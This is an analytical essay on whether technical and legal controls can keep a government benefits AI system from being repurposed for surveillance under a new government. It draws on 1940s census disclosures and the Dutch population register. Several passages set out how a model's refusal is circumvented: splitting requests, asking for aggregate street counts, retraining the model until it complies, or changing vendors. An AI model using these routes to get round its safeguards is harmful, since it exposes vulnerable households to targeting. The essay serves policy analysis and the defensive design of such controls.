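# Can technical controls keep a government benefits AI from being used for surveillance after power changes hands?

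## Purpose limitation, the four controls and the test they must pass

Governments that pay pensions, health cover or food aid keep files on recipients' addresses, incomes, household members and often immigration status, and agencies increasingly use AI to process these files. The records and the software used to decide and pay benefits make up a benefit system. In many countries, a rule called purpose limitation bars whoever collects personal data for one stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. Repurposing means using a system, a model or a dataset for something other than what its makers built or collected it for. The risk of repurposing grows when an election, a new agency head or an occupying army puts the files under a successor, meaning whoever controls the government or agency after the change. The successor made none of the promises under which people handed over their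 details. Most of the evidence about such changes comes from ordinary databases, because AI assistants are new to benefit agencies.

In an invented case, a national benefits agency runs an AI assistant over its files on 2 million households. Caseworkers ask it in plain language whether a family still qualifies, which document is missing, or why a payment stopped. The assistant consists of a language model from an outside vendor, software that turns the model's output into database queries, the database, and a log. The files include immigration status because eligibility depends on it, and current addresses because the agency mails letters. Then an election brings in new leadership, and an official asks the assistant for the current addresses of all households that include a person without lawful status.

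The request is technically easy. Both fields are already in the same record, and the query is probably simpler than most that caseworkers send in a day.

### Four controls and where they act

In model refusal, the language model declines a request because of how its vendor trained it or because of standing instructions from the agency. In the invented case, it would classify the official's request as immigration enforcement and produce no query. The vendor may reinforce this with a usage policy, its contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. A refusal covers only requests that pass through the model, so a database administrator can run the same search without it. An official can also split the request into harmless-looking pieces, asking for addresses on Monday and status codes on Tuesday.

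Access control consists of software rules, applied at the query layer and the database, that determine which users or programs may read which records. A caseworker, for example, might be able to open only one district's files, one at a time. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), a reform plan from a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, recommends a stricter variant in which officials would apply for access to a purpose instead of a dataset. Each purpose would correspond to a statute and open only the data it needs, and access would close when the statute expired. Nobody could get access to "locate households by immigration status" if the agency's list of purposes did not include it, but whoever maintains the list could add it.

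An audit log sits beside the query layer and records who accessed or queried what, and when, but it does not block anything. Its value depends on the entries surviving until someone reads them, and on that person being willing to act. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that outsiders can detect whether entries were later deleted or altered. A common method is to store with each entry a short digital fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so that changing one entry changes every fingerprint after it. Someone outside the agency must keep copies of the fingerprints, or the agency could rewrite the whole chain and present it as the original.

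Architectural separation acts earlier, when the database is designed. It ensures that no single party holds all the data or keys that another use would need. A separate office could check immigration status and send the agency only a yes or a no on eligibility. Trahan's office describes a working example in US food aid, the National Accuracy Clearinghouse, which looks for people enrolled in two states at once. State agencies convert names, birth dates and Social Security numbers into a cryptographic hash, a scrambled string that is always the same for the same input, and send only that. The clearinghouse compares the strings and never stores the identifiers. It went live in February 2024, and 11 states had joined when the office wrote. A hash alone is weak protection, because a Social Security number has only nine digits and a computer can hash every possible one and look for matches. To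 prevent this, the states have to mix in a secret that the clearinghouse never receives.

### When a control binds a successor

A control binds a successor only if removing it requires the help of someone the successor does not command. The sophistication of the mechanism matters only insofar as it makes that help necessary.

Threshold decryption requires a set number of separate key holders to cooperate before anyone can read the data. If the agency encrypts the immigration-status field this way, with *n* key holders of whom any *k* must cooperate, a successor who commands *m* of them can read the field whenever *m* ≥ *k*. With five holders and a threshold of three, the new leadership cannot read the field with two loyal appointees but can with three, even though the cryptography is the same. The drawback is that any *n* − *k* + 1 holders, again three in this example, can halt ordinary payments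 that depend on the field by refusing to cooperate.

*Data, DOGE & Danger*, a set of conference slides from May 2026 by Bernstein, Borges and colleagues, lists the usual safeguards on American federal data systems, including risk assessments, signatures, passwords and activity logs. It adds that officials of high enough rank can bypass them if they are willing to accept the risk, and that the guardrails fail "if everyone just 'does what they are told'". This places the weak point in the chain of command rather than the software. The speakers include a former privacy adviser at the US health department and a former chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, and one of the speakers is a whistleblower. Their claim rests on their judgement as practitioners, and they give no count of cases.

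A control that can't stop a successor outright fails the test, but it may still be worth having if it delays repurposing, exposes it or makes it harder. In the invented case, prevention means that the new leadership never gets the list unless an outsider helps. Delay means that it gets the list in eight months instead of an afternoon, which can matter a good deal because addresses go stale, courts have time to rule and families have time to find a lawyer. Detection means that someone outside the agency learns of the query, which helps very little unless that person can sue, publish or cut off funds. Making repurposing harder means that the successor needs more engineers, more money or a public fight, and some successors will decide against it.

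### What a successor can do

The powers of a successor run roughly from the cheapest to the most drastic.

1. **Instruct staff.** The new leadership orders an employee to run the query. Any safeguard that exists only as a policy memo ends here, unless the employee refuses.
2. **Replace staff.** The leadership removes the employee who refused and appoints someone who will comply. The delay lasts as long as the search for a willing replacement.
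3. **Change settings.** An administrator grants the official a wider role, adds a purpose to the permitted list, deletes a line from the model's standing instructions or shortens the time the agency keeps its logs. Plain access control rarely survives this step.
4. **Change code or model.** Engineers rewrite the query layer, switch off the logging, or retrain the model until it stops declining. Retraining requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An agency that runs an openly published model on its own machines has them, and one that reaches the model through the vendor's servers does not. Remote attestation, a hardware-backed proof to an outside party of which software a machine is running, would let the outsider notice the change but not undo it.
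5. **Change vendor.** If the vendor holds to its usage policy, the agency buys a model from a more accommodating one. This costs a procurement round, and perhaps some quality.
6. **Change the law.** A legislature repeals the purpose limitation, or orders a custodian, the body that physically holds the data and can grant or refuse access to it, to hand the data over. Lawmakers have suspended even the secrecy of the census in wartime.
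7. **Seize hardware.** Police or soldiers take the servers. Protection then rests on what the machines never held, or on keys that sit with people the successor cannot reach.

Successors do not have to gain these powers in order. An occupying army may start with control of the servers, while a minister with a compliant staff needs only the power to give instructions. In the hypothetical case, that power is also enough to get around the model's refusal if there is no other control, because the minister can tell an employee with database access to search the records without the assistant.

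Changing the law ranks high on the list because it should be slow and public. Whether it is depends on which rule the successor has to change, and European and American rules differ sharply on this.

### Purpose limitation in European law

Both bodies of law descend from the Code of Fair Information Practice, which an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed in 1973. One of its five tenets was that people must be able to prevent information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The Association of Public Data Users' *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026) calls the code the basis of privacy laws around the world.

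The current European version is Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible.

Article 6(4) sets out how to judge compatibility for everything else. The judge, in the first instance, is the controller, the body that determines why and how the data is processed, and in the invented case that is the agency under its new leadership. It has to weigh at least five factors:

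- any link between the old purpose and the new one. Paying benefits and locating people for removal have little in common beyond the file;
- the context of collection, especially the relation between the person and the controller. A family that needs food aid had small room to decline the questions;
- the nature of the data. Health and ethnic origin are among the specially protected categories, but immigration status as such is not on that list;
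- the possible consequences for the person, which here include detention;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which do nothing for a household when the whole point of the query is its address.

An honest assessment would very probably find the request incompatible, but the agency may not make one. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, which first circulated in January 2024, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR principle "rather toothless" in practice, partly because processors apply the criteria to themselves and partly because enforcement is weak. But at least on paper, a new minister does not command the courts, where people can bring a case, or the independent supervisory authorities that the GDPR provides for in every member state.

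A government with a parliamentary majority can authorise a new use more directly by passing a law. The agency can then skip the five factors if the law is a necessary and proportionate measure to protect one of the objectives in Article 23. IITR's *EU General Data Protection Regulation (EU GDPR) Article 23*, a reprint by a German data-protection consultancy, begins the list of objectives with national security, defence, public security, and the prevention and prosecution of crime. The list also includes other important objectives of general public interest. It does not name immigration enforcement, so a government would have to fit that purpose under one of these headings. The law must also respect the essence of fundamental rights. According to the copy published by DATUREX, another German consultancy, it must specify, where relevant, the purposes, the categories of data, the controllers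 involved, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse. A vague one-line authorisation would therefore be vulnerable to challenge in court. The GDPR does not apply to the police when they investigate crime, and a separate directive governs what they do with the data once they have it.

Amending the GDPR itself is much slower. The European Commission has to propose a change, and Parliament and the Council of member-state governments then decide on an equal footing, as shown in the European Parliament's procedural file for a current attempt, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Commission published this proposal, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*. Among other things, it would amend the further-processing rule in Article 5(1)(b), according to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission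 EU digital omnibus package*. In March 2026, the digital-rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a first Council compromise had removed several of the most far-reaching GDPR changes. The data-law part still awaited agreement on 18 June, according to the law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), so the rule had not changed seven months after the Commission published its proposal.

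### Purpose limitation in American law

The United States has no general equivalent. The *Privacy Act of 1974*, which Congress passed after Watergate, covers federal records. An agency may not disclose a record about an individual without that person's written consent, unless one of 13 exceptions applies. Tax returns have a stricter confidentiality statute, section 6103 of the tax code.

Two definitions weaken the protection before any exception applies. An "individual" is a US citizen or a lawful permanent resident, so the people the official in the invented case wants to find have no rights under the Act, although a citizen child in the same household does. The Act covers records in a "system of records", meaning a group from which the agency actually retrieves information by name, number or other personal identifier. Caseworkers open files by case number, so the agency's main database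 would qualify. APDU's primer explains that records an agency retrieves only by subject, date or state do not qualify. An AI system that used a separate copy, which staff searched only by attributes such as immigration status and district, might on this reading fall outside the Act, though a court could well take a less literal view.

The "need to know" exception allows disclosure to employees of the same agency who need the record for their duties. "Agency" here means the whole cabinet department. *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) notes that those duties need not be compatible with the original reason for collection, and that the department does not have to give notice or keep a record of the disclosure. If the benefits office and the immigration police belonged to one department, the Act would place almost no barrier to sharing records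 between them. A federal appeals panel considered this exception in the litigation over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team that President Trump set up in January 2025 to overhaul federal technology. The panel thought plaintiffs would have difficulty showing that the team lacked a need to know, because its responsibilities were so broad. A successor government that defines its employees' duties therefore has considerable influence over what counts as a need.

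Departments usually share records with each other under a "routine use", which is a disclosure outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. Congress did not define "compatible". To add a routine use, an agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, naming the recipients and the purpose. It also reports the change to the White House budget office (OMB) and to committees of both houses of Congress, and waits 30 days for public comments. Officials must consider the comments but do not have to answer them. They also do not have to notify the people whose data they already hold.

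Agencies across the whole government can use the procedure at once. In March 2025 an executive order gave agencies 90 days to add a routine use for sending records to the Treasury to detect fraud and improper payments, and in August OMB supplied the exact wording. In their slides, Bernstein and Borges count more than 300 notices that agencies have since updated. They also list passing the data from the Treasury to the Department of Homeland Security as one way officials use this authority. Trahan's office concludes that the compatibility requirement has become a procedural step that agencies complete easily. That is a partisan source on a partisan subject, but a federal study commission made a similar complaint a few years after the Act passed, and the non-partisan World Privacy Forum's *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud* finds that the standard "did not effectively limit disclosures".

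The law-enforcement exception should be narrower, because the head of the requesting agency must ask in writing and specify the portion of the record and the enforcement activity. According to APDU, agencies cannot use it to "generate leads" and should already have a particular case. A request for every household with a certain status looks like lead generation. Yet Bernstein and colleagues list this exception first among the authorities that officials have repeatedly cited for moving data to Homeland Security.

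The Act's most demanding provisions concern computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records. Before a match, the agencies must sign a written agreement that lists the data elements, the legal authority and the limits on sharing the records further. Each agency's Data Integrity Board must approve the agreement, which lasts at most 18 months, with one possible extension of a year. Before an agency cuts a person's benefits because of a match, it must give the person notice and a chance to contest the result. It must also verify the result unless the board has found the data reliable enough. But the definition of a matching program covers only checks on eligibility for federal benefits, recovery of benefit debts and comparisons of federal personnel records. A match to find people for deportation falls outside this definition, so it requires less paperwork than a check on whether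 a family earns too much for food aid.

Even within their scope, the boards are weak by this test. The agency head designates every member except the inspector general, who cannot chair the board. If a board rejects an agreement, either agency can appeal to the director of OMB, a presidential appointee, who can approve it after finding it lawful, cost-effective and in the public interest.

Enforcement after the fact is no stronger. Wilful unlawful disclosure is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $5,000, and the Justice Department, which answers to the same president, decides whether to prosecute. Individuals can sue for damages if the violation was intentional or wilful. The Act itself does not let them get a court order to stop an unlawful disclosure (Congressional Research Service, *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)*, 2025). The plaintiffs in the DOGE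 cases instead sued under general administrative law, which required them to show a concrete injury and, for urgent relief, an irreparable one. Lower courts disagreed, and by September 2025 higher courts had set aside or suspended two of the injunctions plaintiffs had won.

| Rule | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 6 | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | No agreement seven months after the latest proposal |
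| National law using the room in Article 23 | A national legislature, subject to review by courts | As fast as it can pass a bill |
| Text of the Privacy Act | Congress and the president | No fixed minimum; no structural reform since 1974 |
| A routine use | The agency, by public notice | 30 days after publication |
| Who has a need to know | The department, by assigning duties | The same day |
| A matching agreement | The agencies and their boards, or OMB on appeal | 30 days after notice to Congress |

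A new American administration can add a routine use without approval from anyone outside the executive branch, though somebody may then challenge it in court. Changing the European text is harder for a new national government, because it needs the agreement of other governments and of a parliament it does not control.

### When the data stays put and the model moves

All these rules apply to records about identifiable people. A trained model raises a further problem because an agency can copy and use it without the records it was trained on. During training, software adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit the patterns in the records. Those patterns remain in the weights even if the agency locks the records away or deletes them.

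Suppose the invented agency had also trained a small scoring model on its 2 million files to predict which applications would need a check of immigration documents. New leadership copies the weights and runs the model on a list of electricity customers. This produces guesses about the immigration status of families who never applied for benefits, without any benefit file leaving the agency. Many of the guesses will be wrong, but that doesn't protect the people at those addresses.

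Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier work through a medical version. A university hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric illness from patients' voices, with their consent and to improve treatment. An insurer obtains the model and uses it on people who call its telephone line. In their analysis, the purpose attached to the patients' data is lost at the second of three stages. Training uses personal data, so the GDPR applies. The stored model may be anonymous if its makers used suitable techniques, and then the GDPR no longer applies to it. When the insurer runs the model on a caller, the output is personal data again, but about a different person, and nothing ties it to the purpose for which the patients gave their recordings. The stored model is not always anonymous, because models can memorise parts of their training data, and Biega and Finck note in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation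 in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) that removing personal data from a trained model takes substantial resources. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that the gap exists even if the model is not anonymous, since it also endangers people whose data was never used in training.

Their remedy is to apply purpose limitation to the model as well as to the records. Their first definition limits the training, use and transfer of a model to the purposes for which its training data was collected. Their second requires anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, to be able to prove why the data was originally collected and to keep the model to that purpose. Before training, the developer would also assess what harmful secondary uses the model might have, including unintended ones. If any were high-risk, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. A supervisory authority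 could then forbid open publication of the weights and require hosted access, in which outsiders send queries to a model that stays on its maker's servers. They analysed the EU's AI Act before its final text appeared, and argue that it left this gap open because it regulated risky uses but not the transfer of a model from one user to another.

The standard objection to purpose limitation is that it wastes the value of data. Biega and Finck cite Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, who held that big data reaches its potential only if people can reuse it for different purposes "over and over again", and Moerel and Prins, who concluded that the principle would have to be abandoned. Biega and Finck respond with experiments in search, recommendation and image recognition in which additional data brought diminishing returns, so systems could often work with much less. This answers the concern about quantity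 better than the concern about reuse, since a valuable second use may be one that nobody foresaw. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue instead that patients and claimants will share data more readily if they can trust that the resulting model will be used only for its intended purpose. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect.

General-purpose models are a harder case. The language model in the agency's assistant learned from text that millions of people wrote for their own reasons, so there is no single purpose of collection to prove. Read literally, the second definition would rule out most such models. The proposal also would not cover the official's original request, because the assistant fetches the addresses from the database and does not store them in its weights. Ordinary data-protection law has to deal with that request.

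The proposal also depends on who keeps the register. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are mainly concerned with companies, such as insurers and employers, that reuse a model built by others. A public authority is an outside check on those companies, but a government that repurposes its own model may also control the authority. It could then easily register "public security" as an additional purpose of the scoring model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest giving the task to the European Commission's AI Office, which would at least put the decision outside the control of any one national government.

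## Census and population registers in the 1940s

During the Second World War, governments used population files to find members of minorities, although officials had collected the data for statistics or everyday administration. In the United States, the same government promised census secrecy in 1940 and changed the law two years later. In the Netherlands, a German occupation government took over a population register that Dutch officials had completed just before the war. Clerks and punch-card machines did what a database query would do now, but like the benefit files in the invented case, the files combined a name, an address and a field that marked some people out.

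Neither file was a benefit system. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, distinguish statistical data, in which names are used only to check and analyse the answers, from administrative data, which an agency needs in identifiable form to tax people or provide services. Benefit records are administrative. The American census was statistical, and by 1940 the law as written limited its use more strictly than the Privacy Act limits the use of benefit records today. The census is therefore a favourable test of whether legal secrecy can bind a determined government.

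### Census secrecy before 1942

That secrecy was fairly new. From 1790 to 1840, the law required census takers to post their returns in public places so that people could correct mistakes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's own history, *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*. In 1910, President Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army service or the regulation of immigration, and that nobody could be harmed by answering. But the non-disclosure clause in that census's statute covered only businesses. *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson, 2022) finds that for most of the country's history, officials released individual answers under set rules while banning published tables that would identify anyone.

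During the First World War, officials in the Wilson administration argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law, and the Bureau gave draft boards and the Justice Department transcripts from the 1910 census for use in draft-evasion cases. A government legal opinion of June 1917 left the decision to the census director, on the grounds that disclosure for this purpose did not appear to harm anyone. In 1920 the Justice Department asked for information from the new census about the citizenship of people in Toledo, Ohio, to use in deportation cases. The government's lawyers again left the decision to the director.

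Congress closed the gap in 1929 with a law, quoted by Anderson and Seltzer in *Discussion*, that restricted census answers to statistical purposes and allowed only sworn census employees to examine individual reports. It also prohibited any use of the information "to the detriment" of the person it described. The rule held through the 1930s. When the Women's Bureau, another federal agency, wanted the names, addresses and occupations of women in Rochester, New York, the attorney general ruled that the census office could not supply them. The census office also refused the FBI, including in a case about a Japanese American, and the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, cited these refusals as the reason for seeking a change in the law.

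Getting that change took five attempts.

| When | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1939 | The Justice Department drafts a bill to open individual census reports to the FBI and military intelligence | Census director William Lane Austin objects, and President Roosevelt drops the bill in early 1940 |
| Mid-1941 | Austin's replacement, J.C. Capt, proposes a milder bill for "the national defense program" | The Senate passes it in August, and a suspicious House Census Committee lets it languish |
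| December 1941 | Days after Pearl Harbor, Capt asks for an executive order to get around the ban | The effort fails |
| Early 1942 | Supporters try to put the repeal into the administration's draft of a war powers bill | The budget director refuses to include it |
| February 1942 | The commerce secretary sends the repeal to the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment | It becomes law on 27 March |

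Austin used his power as custodian to refuse. The administration forced him into retirement in early 1941, after Roosevelt's re-election, and replaced him with Capt, who had handled political patronage appointments for the 1940 census. Within days Capt was working to repeal the rule that Austin had defended. Austin, the White House budget office and a congressional committee together delayed the repeal by more than two years, but the resistance ended soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The amendment went through a different House committee from the one that had stalled the 1941 bill, and the president signed it 51 days after the commerce secretary's letter.

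The purpose was also public. In February 1942 the New York Times reported that officials wanted the census answers of Japanese residents in coastal areas to help in "mopping up" those who had eluded evacuation orders.

The repeal became section 1402 of the *Second War Powers Act* (1942). It let the commerce secretary, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", give any record "now or hereafter" in the department's possession to any agency whose head requested it in writing for use in connection with the war. The word "now" covered the answers that people had given in the 1940 census under a promise of secrecy. Congress could therefore remove the secrecy rules from data the government already held, without running a new census under weaker rules.

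### Tables that named nobody

The Bureau began helping before the war powers bill became law. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) dates the Bureau's first special release on people of Japanese ancestry to two days after Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 the Bureau provided the military with counts by census tract, an area of a few thousand people. In late February it sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help the army plan the removal, and it supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. In March, six days before the bill became law, Capt telegraphed Dedrick not to let himself be "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices" that did not suit the emergency.

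These tables and maps contained no names, but in its report on the operation, the War Department called the 1940 census its most important single source of information before the evacuation. In *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, Okamura quoted that passage to the federal commission that later investigated the internment of about 120,000 people.

Counts were enough because the army meant to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, so it mainly needed to know where to go and how many people to expect. Suppose a town has 2,000 households on 80 blocks, and 100 of them belong to the targeted group. Without block counts, soldiers have to knock on 2,000 doors. If a table shows that 80 of the 100 live on four blocks of 25 households each, soldiers can find those 80 by knocking on 100 doors. Kenneth Prewitt, a later census director, told LAist in *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped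 Make Japanese American Internment Possible* that the data revealed no individual's identity but showed the authorities which blocks to visit.

Seltzer and Anderson call such figures mesodata, meaning totals for areas small enough that someone can act on them locally. Mesodata fall between macrodata, which are totals for large areas such as states, and microdata, which are records about individuals. How small the area must be depends on the group and the place. A count for a village may be as useful to the police as a count for one city block, and a group scattered across a region is harder to find with either kind of count.

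The legality of the tables is still disputed. Nearly all the planning came before section 1402 became law, so the 1929 Act applied. Okamura argued that imprisonment was plainly a detriment to the people who had answered the census. Vincent Barabba, the census director in 1980, replied that Congress had aimed the detriment clause at officials who received identifiable records and had not forbidden harmful uses of totals. No court had tested that reading, and the attorney general, who would have had to prosecute, belonged to the administration that ordered the removal. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that there was a violation of the spirit of the law, "if not the letter". That seems fair for the tables, though the clause's broad wording supports Okamura's argument about detriment more than Barabba's.

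The weakness remained after the war. In 2004 it emerged that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security 2000 census tabulations of Arab Americans by postal code. The figures were already public, and the Bureau broke no law. The department said it wanted them to plan the languages of airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer dismiss as absurd.

An AI assistant in a benefits agency could easily repeat this. Even if its vendor had trained it to refuse requests about named individuals, an official could ask how many households on each street include someone without lawful status, which would look like a planning statistic. A rule restricting access to individual records would not stop this request unless it also covered totals computed from them. Statistical agencies reduce this risk by merging small areas, suppressing small counts, or swapping some households' records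 between places so that tables are slightly inaccurate on purpose. These methods protect figures that leave the agency, but they do much less against a successor who controls it and can query the accurate records, and a benefits office has to keep accurate addresses to send its letters.

### The list of names in Washington

The second disclosure was much smaller but named individuals. On 4 August 1943 the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked the Commerce Department for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. Census officials supplied them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The list went to the Secret Service, which was then part of the Treasury. The Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* puts the number of names at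 79, while The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* puts it at 76. The youngest person on the list was one year old at the time of the census, and another worked for the Census Bureau.

The official reason for the request was the president's safety. In March 1942 a man on a train to the Manzanar internment camp in California had said that someone ought to have the guts to kill Roosevelt. By 17 months later, when the request was made, doctors had committed him to a hospital for schizophrenia. Nothing links him to the people on the list except ancestry. Anderson and Seltzer could not establish whether the Secret Service put any of them under surveillance.

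Seltzer thought the speed of the reply pointed to "a well-established path" for such requests. This is an inference, and the two researchers found no similar list for other parts of the country. They did find references to five later requests from law-enforcement or surveillance agencies, none of them about Japanese Americans. Requests for business data were frequent. By August 1942 Stuart Rice, the budget office's head of statistical standards, had counted at least 31 requests from three agencies in about three months. In February 1943 the Treasury asked for mailing lists of shops so it could send them war-bond posters. The Commerce Department pointed out that the request needed the treasury secretary's signature, but began sending the lists weeks before the signed letter arrived.

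In eight of the nine episodes of business disclosure that Anderson and Seltzer documented, the agencies got what they asked for. The exception was a request for plant data from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. A business association had collected much of the data privately, and the commerce secretary feared "severe criticism from the Industry" if the Bureau passed it on. The Authority withdrew its request. The law would probably no longer have prevented the transfer, but the Bureau depended on firms that it could not command, and the risk of angering them was enough to stop it.

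An executive order of May 1942 set up a paper version of an audit log. Agencies had to make their requests in writing to the commerce secretary and send Rice's office a copy of any request "of a statistical character." A request for names to put under surveillance is not statistical, so this wording exempted the disclosures that most needed watching. The system also worked poorly for the requests it did cover. Rice wrote to three agencies to complain that they had not sent him copies, and once transfers became routine, agencies often went straight to census officials.

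Anderson and Seltzer found no trace of the disclosures in the Census Bureau's archived records. They found copies of Morgenthau's request and of the replies, which carried Capt's initials, in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, whose office handled letters between departments. The list itself was in Roosevelt's presidential library. The evidence survived because other offices had kept copies, which is also why someone outside the agency must hold the fingerprints of a tamper-evident log. But the researchers presented their findings in March 2007, more than 63 years after the disclosure, which corrected the historical record but was too late to help anyone on the list.

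Okamura reproduces a television script that he says the Bureau used to promote the census. The script praises the Bureau for refusing to give the War Department the names of Japanese Americans on the coast. A Bureau publication of 1988 still stated that the War Department could not obtain names and addresses from the 1940 census. Prewitt apologised in 2000 for the small-area tables and for years of misleading accounts, but left open whether the Bureau had released individual records. When he saw the documents in 2007, he called the evidence convincing. Seltzer told The Honolulu Advertiser that most officials who issued the denials probably did not know what had happened. If so, they sincerely vouched for a safeguard that had failed, which is a good reason not to rely on a custodian's word alone.

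Anderson and Seltzer concluded that the Census Bureau's 1943 disclosure was legal because the Second War Powers Act permitted it. Fordham University, Seltzer's employer, summarised their finding by saying that the Bureau "broke no law".

### Rules copied from a statute

That conclusion matters for anyone who builds a control by translating a law into software. If the Bureau had kept its records in a database in 1943, an access rule copied word for word from the 1929 Act would have let only sworn census employees open an individual record. But the law had changed in March 1942, so the director could have told an administrator to change the rule, and the administrator would have had no legal ground to object. A rule to "release only what the law permits" would not have needed editing, because the change in the law would have changed what the rule allowed.

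Likewise, a model trained to refuse unlawful requests would have had no reason to refuse Morgenthau's. It might have refused if its vendor had trained it to avoid targeting people by ancestry regardless of the law. But that rule would have come from the vendor rather than Congress, and the vendor would have had to defend it against a wartime government.

A statutory rule still binds many people. The census confidentiality rule bound the FBI until the statute was changed, and it took effect again after section 1402 lapsed at the end of March 1947. Later that year the Munitions Board, a federal defence body, asked for confidential returns from the census of manufactures. After long consultations between departments, officials agreed to release them only if the firms concerned signed waivers. But state governors and courts could still obtain certain individual records until Congress removed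 that permission in 1976, and no change in the law could take back the lists that other agencies already had.

The restored secrecy rule held in 1980, when four FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant for completed questionnaires, as part of an investigation into alleged payroll fraud. A census employee argued that the warrant did not override the secrecy law and called her superiors. The directors of the two agencies agreed by telephone that the forms would stay in the Census Bureau's custody, and officials put them in a room with two locks, with one key held by the FBI and the other by a census official. Only sworn census employees could go in, and only when an FBI agent was present to see the door opened. This arrangement was a physical version of threshold decryption, and it worked because neither agency commanded the other, but a president who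 commanded both could have ordered them to unlock the room.

Okamura assumed that Congress could always pass another war powers act, so he suggested moving identifiable census records into the physical custody of the federal courts, which would seal them for a fixed period. The president would then need another branch of government to cooperate. This would improve on keeping the files in the Commerce Department, but the courts were not a reliable obstacle in the 1940s. They upheld Roosevelt's wartime measures against Japanese Americans, and a judge would have had to decide whether to defy a statute that applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

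### The Dutch population register

In the Netherlands the new authority had much less to change, because Dutch officials had spent the 1930s building a comprehensive population register for administration and statistics, which included an entry for religion. In 1938 H.W. Methorst, the head of the national statistical office, described a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of town halls and support social research. The register kept current addresses, which a census does not, so it resembles a modern benefit system more closely than the American census does.

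Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. By early 1941 J.L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of the registration office, had adapted the general system to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti, whom the records called Gypsies. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that these registers and the accompanying identity cards played an important part in the arrests that led to deportation and the death camps. The German commissioner for administration and justice stressed the importance of registration in September 1941.

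Lentz could have refused, or at least worked slowly, but he did neither. Seltzer and Anderson compared him with officials in several other countries, including Capt and Dedrick, and found that career opportunism and professional zeal explained their conduct better than ideology or fear. They caution that their cases may not be representative and that the abuses these men assisted differed greatly in gravity. The finding is still a problem for any safeguard that relies on expert staff, because the person best able to obstruct the misuse of a system may also be the one most proud to show what it can do.

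About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. A comparison of three countries cannot establish whether the register caused the difference. Historians also point to the kind of occupation. A civilian administration with strong SS influence ran the Netherlands, while Belgium and northern France were under military government for most of the period. Hiding places, escape routes and the conduct of local police also differed.

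A comparison within the Netherlands controls for some of this. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, although they faced the same occupiers and police. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration. This is stronger evidence than the national figures, but the refugees had also fled the Nazis once already, and may have been quicker to distrust an official order and go into hiding. The register very probably made the deportations faster and more complete, but nobody can say by how much.

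A successor had to do far more to use the records in the United States than in the Netherlands. The American security agencies needed a new census director and an act of Congress before they could lawfully have names, which took from 1939 to 1942. The occupiers of the Netherlands had the building, the cards and the staff. They needed no vote in parliament, and Dutch confidentiality rules bound them only as far as they chose. Legal safeguards are precarious in a national crisis, as Seltzer and Anderson argue, and more so under foreign control.

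The Taliban similarly inherited biometric records, including fingerprints and iris scans, when the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021. The government and its foreign backers had collected them for payroll, identity documents and security checks. Because people cannot change their fingerprints, such records can identify them even if they throw away their identity cards or live under another name.

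### Deletion and the empty field

Seltzer and Anderson write that the ultimate safeguard is not to gather or keep data that ties a person to a vulnerable group. The Dutch authorities came to the same view shortly after the war and removed religion from the census and the population register. They also kept the register decentralised. A 1978 French law bars computer storage of data on a person's racial origins, religious opinions or trade union membership.

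If the Dutch had removed the entry in 1939, the occupiers would still have had everyone's name, address and family relations. They could have guessed from surnames, seized synagogue membership lists, or ordered Jews to come forward, and many people would have obeyed. But if someone did not come forward, officials would have had no answer on file to check. The experience of the refugees suggests that removing the entry would have saved lives, perhaps many.

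Without a question on race in the 1940 US census, there would have been no block maps or Washington list. The army would still have had other sources for foreign nationals, who had to register with the government. Citizens of Japanese ancestry did not have to report their whereabouts, and Okamura suggests this is why the army turned to the census to locate some of them. The army would probably still have carried out the removal, but more slowly and missing more people.

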